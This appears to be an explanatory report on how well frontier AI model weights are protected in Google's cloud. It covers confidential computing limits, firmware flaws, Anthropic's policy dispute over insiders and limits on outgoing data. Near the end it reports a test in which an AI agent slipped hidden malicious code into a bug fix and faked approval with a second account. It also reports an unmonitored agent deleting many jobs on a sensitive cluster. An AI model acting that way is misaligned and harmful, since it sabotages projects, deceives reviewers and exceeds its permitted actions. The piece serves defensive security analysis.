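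Intel and AMD told both sets of researchers that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable limit for a chip company to set. An outsider would find it difficult to attach such a device unnoticed in one of Google's data centres, but Google itself could do it much more easily. Confidential computing can therefore stop a curious administrator with only software access, but it can't guarantee secrecy from an operator willing to open its own servers.

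### Flaws in firmware and software

Some attacks need no physical access. Google's researchers found that certain AMD processors would accept microcode (the low-level instructions that control a chip) that AMD had not approved. An attacker with full administrative control of the host could use the flaw to read or alter a Confidential VM protected by SEV-SNP, which is meant to prevent such access. Google fixed its machines and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the firmware versions that customers can look for in an attestation report to confirm the fix.

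Google and Intel have also examined TDX together. Their first review, published in 2023, confirmed ten vulnerabilities, which Intel dealt with before the processors went into general use. A second, in February 2026, found five more. In August 2026, Google Cloud announced another group of TDX firmware flaws that could compromise the integrity of a protected machine. Google deserves credit for looking for these problems and publishing them, but the repeated discoveries suggest that more remain.

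Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe, so even perfect hardware can't protect a lab from mistakes in its own code. If the program that answers users' requests has a serious bug, an intruder can exploit it over the internet and reach the weights from inside the TEE, where they are decrypted. An employee who can approve new software could also authorise a version that leaks the weights. Labs can reduce both risks by keeping the protected software small and requiring several people to approve each change.

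For a correctly configured machine, with the key held outside Google and an independent verifier, the protection against each kind of attacker looks like this:

| Attacker | Would confidential computing stop them? |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same host | Usually, even if they break into the hypervisor, though side channels may remain |
| A cloud administrator working remotely | Yes, unless they know of an unpatched firmware flaw |
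| A technician who can open the server | Not if they have the skill and time to attach a device to its memory |
| Google acting as a company | Only in part, because it controls the building |
| A hacker who exploits a bug in the lab's serving software | No |
| A lab employee | Often, if they only operate the model; no, if they control the key or can approve software alone |
| A foreign intelligence agency | Not reliably, since it can recruit insiders and hoard unknown flaws |
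| A user who trains another model on the answers | No |

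## What AI labs promise about weights held in Google's data centres

Anthropic's promises about weight security are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models. The policy set a level of weight protection, the ASL-3 Security Standard, for the more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model under this standard.

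Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect the same month. It promised that weights under the standard would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, and its list of attackers included "corporate espionage teams". The promise did not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, such as a cloud provider's data centre.

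### The dispute over cloud executives

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy, which promised to stop corporate espionage. Customers could use Claude through many Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions, so he reasoned that copies of the weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, he argued, its staff could falsify access logs or divert a new copy of the model to another machine. A competent team with free access to the hardware could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

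Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised, and he thought people should know how little they could rely on such policies. He didn't think the company was being especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds. Anthropic could do so and still leave cloud executives outside the standard's scope. When Habryka asked whether the weights would be safe from those executives, Clinton pointed to the standard's exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

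Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, told Habryka directly that the threat was out of scope. He counted people at a cloud provider as insiders if they have authorised access, and a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, seemed to support this. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. His main worry for models at that level was terrorists working alone or in small groups, and he thought a theft by Google would not add much to that risk.

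They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought Anthropic had more insiders than its partners did. He said the definition was meant to cover people with authorised access to the weights themselves, but couldn't say why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead.

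That explanation makes the excluded group smaller, but it also weakens Anthropic's defence. If an insider needs authorised access to the weights, rather than just the ability to reach the machines, the policy excludes far fewer people. Most of Google's executives and data centre managers probably aren't insiders under that definition, so Anthropic's policy commits it to stopping them. Habryka made this point in reply, but still put the number of people with both the opportunity and a motive in the hundreds, or perhaps only the tens, depending on whom Anthropic had authorised.

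Karnofsky's other defence was a guess that people without authorisation would probably struggle to extract the weights, even from machines they could log in to. One commenter supported this with the example of Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. This is good evidence that Amazon's remote administrators can't read customers' data, but Habryka was worried about people who could physically open the servers.

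Anthropic's case was weaker for Google's TPUs, because customers still couldn't use them with Google's standard confidential computing a year later. Anthropic may have negotiated something better, but Clinton declined to discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Whether an attempt is worth the risk depends on the expected gain, the chance of getting caught and the loss that would follow. Suppose 30% of a company's share price depends on having the best model, stealing weights makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10), so the theft pays only if getting caught would cost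 less than 30% of that value (0.03 ÷ 0.10).

Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought the consequences would be far worse, with permanent damage to the company and prison for its executives. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions when they had much less to gain.

Habryka has the better reading of the policy. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers, and Anthropic justified excluding sophisticated insiders by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. Few readers would take either phrase to include Google's technicians. Karnofsky is more convincing about the danger, at least for the models of 2025. However, another commenter noticed that any broad exclusion of insiders is a problem, because criminal hackers, whom the policy does promise to stop, often get in by taking over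 an insider's account.

### What Anthropic promises now

Karnofsky offered to push for clearer wording in the next version, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections but no longer lists the attackers they should stop. It now puts that detail in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

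Anthropic barely changed the disputed wording in its February 2026 Risk Report. It still aims to stop corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as before, and it doesn't say whether a cloud provider's staff can be insiders. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer includes the requirement to document security in partners' environments. The closest requirement is that one Anthropic official review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

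The second Risk Report, from August 2026, excludes the same attackers and adds that no frontier developer can currently stop them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing from providers of "uneven security maturity". Anthropic doesn't say which providers it considers weaker. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) objected that the protections had stayed at ASL-3 even though Anthropic now had an unreleased model, Model 2, whose theft would be "extremely bad".

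Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it promises to do itself. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security close to RAND's SL4, which should stop most operations by leading state hackers. Developers would also need protection against their own staff, including the chief executive. But Anthropic wouldn't require companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google were part of such a regime, Anthropic could leave it off the list of attackers to defend against.

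### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, sets out its policy for severe risks in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026). According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raises the security level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". That level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The framework covers Google's own models, so a rival that rents TPUs can't treat it as a promise about the machines it uses.

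OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of 12 company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The framework's 2025 version calls for layered defences around OpenAI's more dangerous models, including data centre security, encryption and strict limits on access. It describes types of protection but doesn't commit OpenAI to one of RAND's security levels, so it is hard to compare with Google DeepMind's policy.

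The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under the code, each developer is expected to name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also calls for confidential computing, where appropriate, to protect weights in use. A lab that trains on TPUs could reasonably argue that Google doesn't yet sell a suitable product.

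METR has written a sample framework for companies that want to follow the code. The sample's minimum is RAND's SL3 goals, including encryption of unreleased weights, with stronger security for riskier models (METR). According to a later version, the code's signatories are expected to go "beyond best practice" (METR (2025)). A lab that met only Google DeepMind's SL2+ would probably fall a little short of the sample's minimum.

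### RAND's measures on a rented computer

RAND's 2024 study recommended measures that a lab could start on with existing technology, and tighter limits on outgoing data for the highest security levels. Google can supply tools for most of these measures, but the lab decides how strictly to use them.

| Measure | What Google Cloud supplies | What the lab must do | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
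| Keep few copies of the weights | Storage controls and access logs | Track every copy and delete old checkpoints | How many copies of Claude are on Google's machines |
| Authorise few people | Access rules for the lab's staff, and approval of access by Google's | Decide who needs access and require a second approver | How many Google employees could reach the weights |
| Harden the interfaces to the model | A perimeter around the lab's projects | Build tools that let researchers use weights without copying them | How well those tools resist attack |
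| Limit outgoing data | Blocks on unauthorised transfers | Set a low limit and watch for breaches | The limits that labs have chosen |
| Run an insider programme | Controls on Google's own staff | Vet and monitor the lab's staff | Whether a lab can check Google's vetting |
| Hire outsiders to attack the system | Google's tests of its own cloud | Test the whole system, including the rented part | Most of the results |
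| Use confidential computing | Protected machines with some GPUs, and TPU 8tx when it arrives | Adapt its software and keep the keys outside Google | Whether any lab uses it for its best model |

Anthropic has disclosed more about how it protects its weights than about how Google does. In its February report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls. A second employee must approve access to weights, for example, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Other controls keep weights out of unapproved storage and reject commands from unapproved networks, even if the attacker has a valid password. These are sensible defences against hackers and Anthropic's own employees, but few of them would hinder someone with access to the systems beneath the virtual machine.

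### Limiting how fast weights can leave

The first control on Anthropic's list limits how quickly data can leave sensitive systems. Transferring a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so a thief might need half a year or more at the lower speed.

One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes per second, or roughly 30,000 tokens of text at four bytes per token. A lab could therefore put a strict bandwidth limit on a group of machines and still answer customers. The limit would be much harder to work under during research, when engineers need to move large files.

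A thief can partly get around the limit by compressing the weights or sending pieces through several connections. Storing each number in half the space, with some loss of quality, would cut the transfer from 93 days to about 46. The limit also only delays a theft, so somebody has to notice the traffic before the transfer finishes. It does little to stop Google, which runs the network and could copy the weights onto a drive inside the building.

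### How secure the weights are in practice

The companies' own descriptions put them close to SL3, but perhaps short of it. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, but Anthropic's standard does not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal weights. Google DeepMind's "2+" label falls between SL2 and SL3. Both companies' statements describe what they are aiming for, and an outside auditor might reach a different view. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls.

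The best-known theft by a Google insider involved chip secrets, not weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips, and the systems that connect them, to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Documents are tiny compared with weights, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed the theft. The case shows that foreign companies can recruit some Google staff, and that Google's controls didn't stop one of them for months.

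Anthropic had a different kind of breach in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label its training data exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. The key let them send questions to the model but did not expose its weights. Zvi worried most that they might have used the answers to train another model.

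Anthropic also disclosed two failures of its monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, it ran its contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026)). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. In the other case, unmonitored AI agents ran on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. Neither failure is known to have exposed any weights, but Anthropic missed the first for eleven months and might also miss a slow theft of weights.

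AI models can attempt skilled attacks on their own. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a genuine bug fix with hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for the change.

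The institute had given the models internet access and removed their normal safeguards, so the runs don't show what an ordinary customer could make the models do. The runs also didn't test Google's cloud or any lab's defences around its weights. But RAND assumes in its lower levels that amateurs and small criminal groups lack the skill for difficult attacks, and that assumption looks weaker if a model can supply some of the skill.

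### The case for purpose-built SL5 facilities

Some security researchers want data centres designed from the start to resist attacks by the most capable states. Such a site might have a network with no connection to the internet, physical limits on the data that can leave, and strict inspection of every device that enters. These features are hard to add to a building full of other customers' machines. Data centres also take years to plan and build, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will probably reach it too late.

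Isolating model weights is difficult for labs because they make money by connecting their models to the internet. A lab could keep its newest model at an isolated site and serve older ones from ordinary clouds, but its researchers would work more slowly and its best product would earn nothing while it was isolated. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, though it planned to finish the first phase of its research before deciding.

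Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends security close to SL4 at that point, but its target date for broadly improving its existing defences is 1 July 2027, which could be months later.
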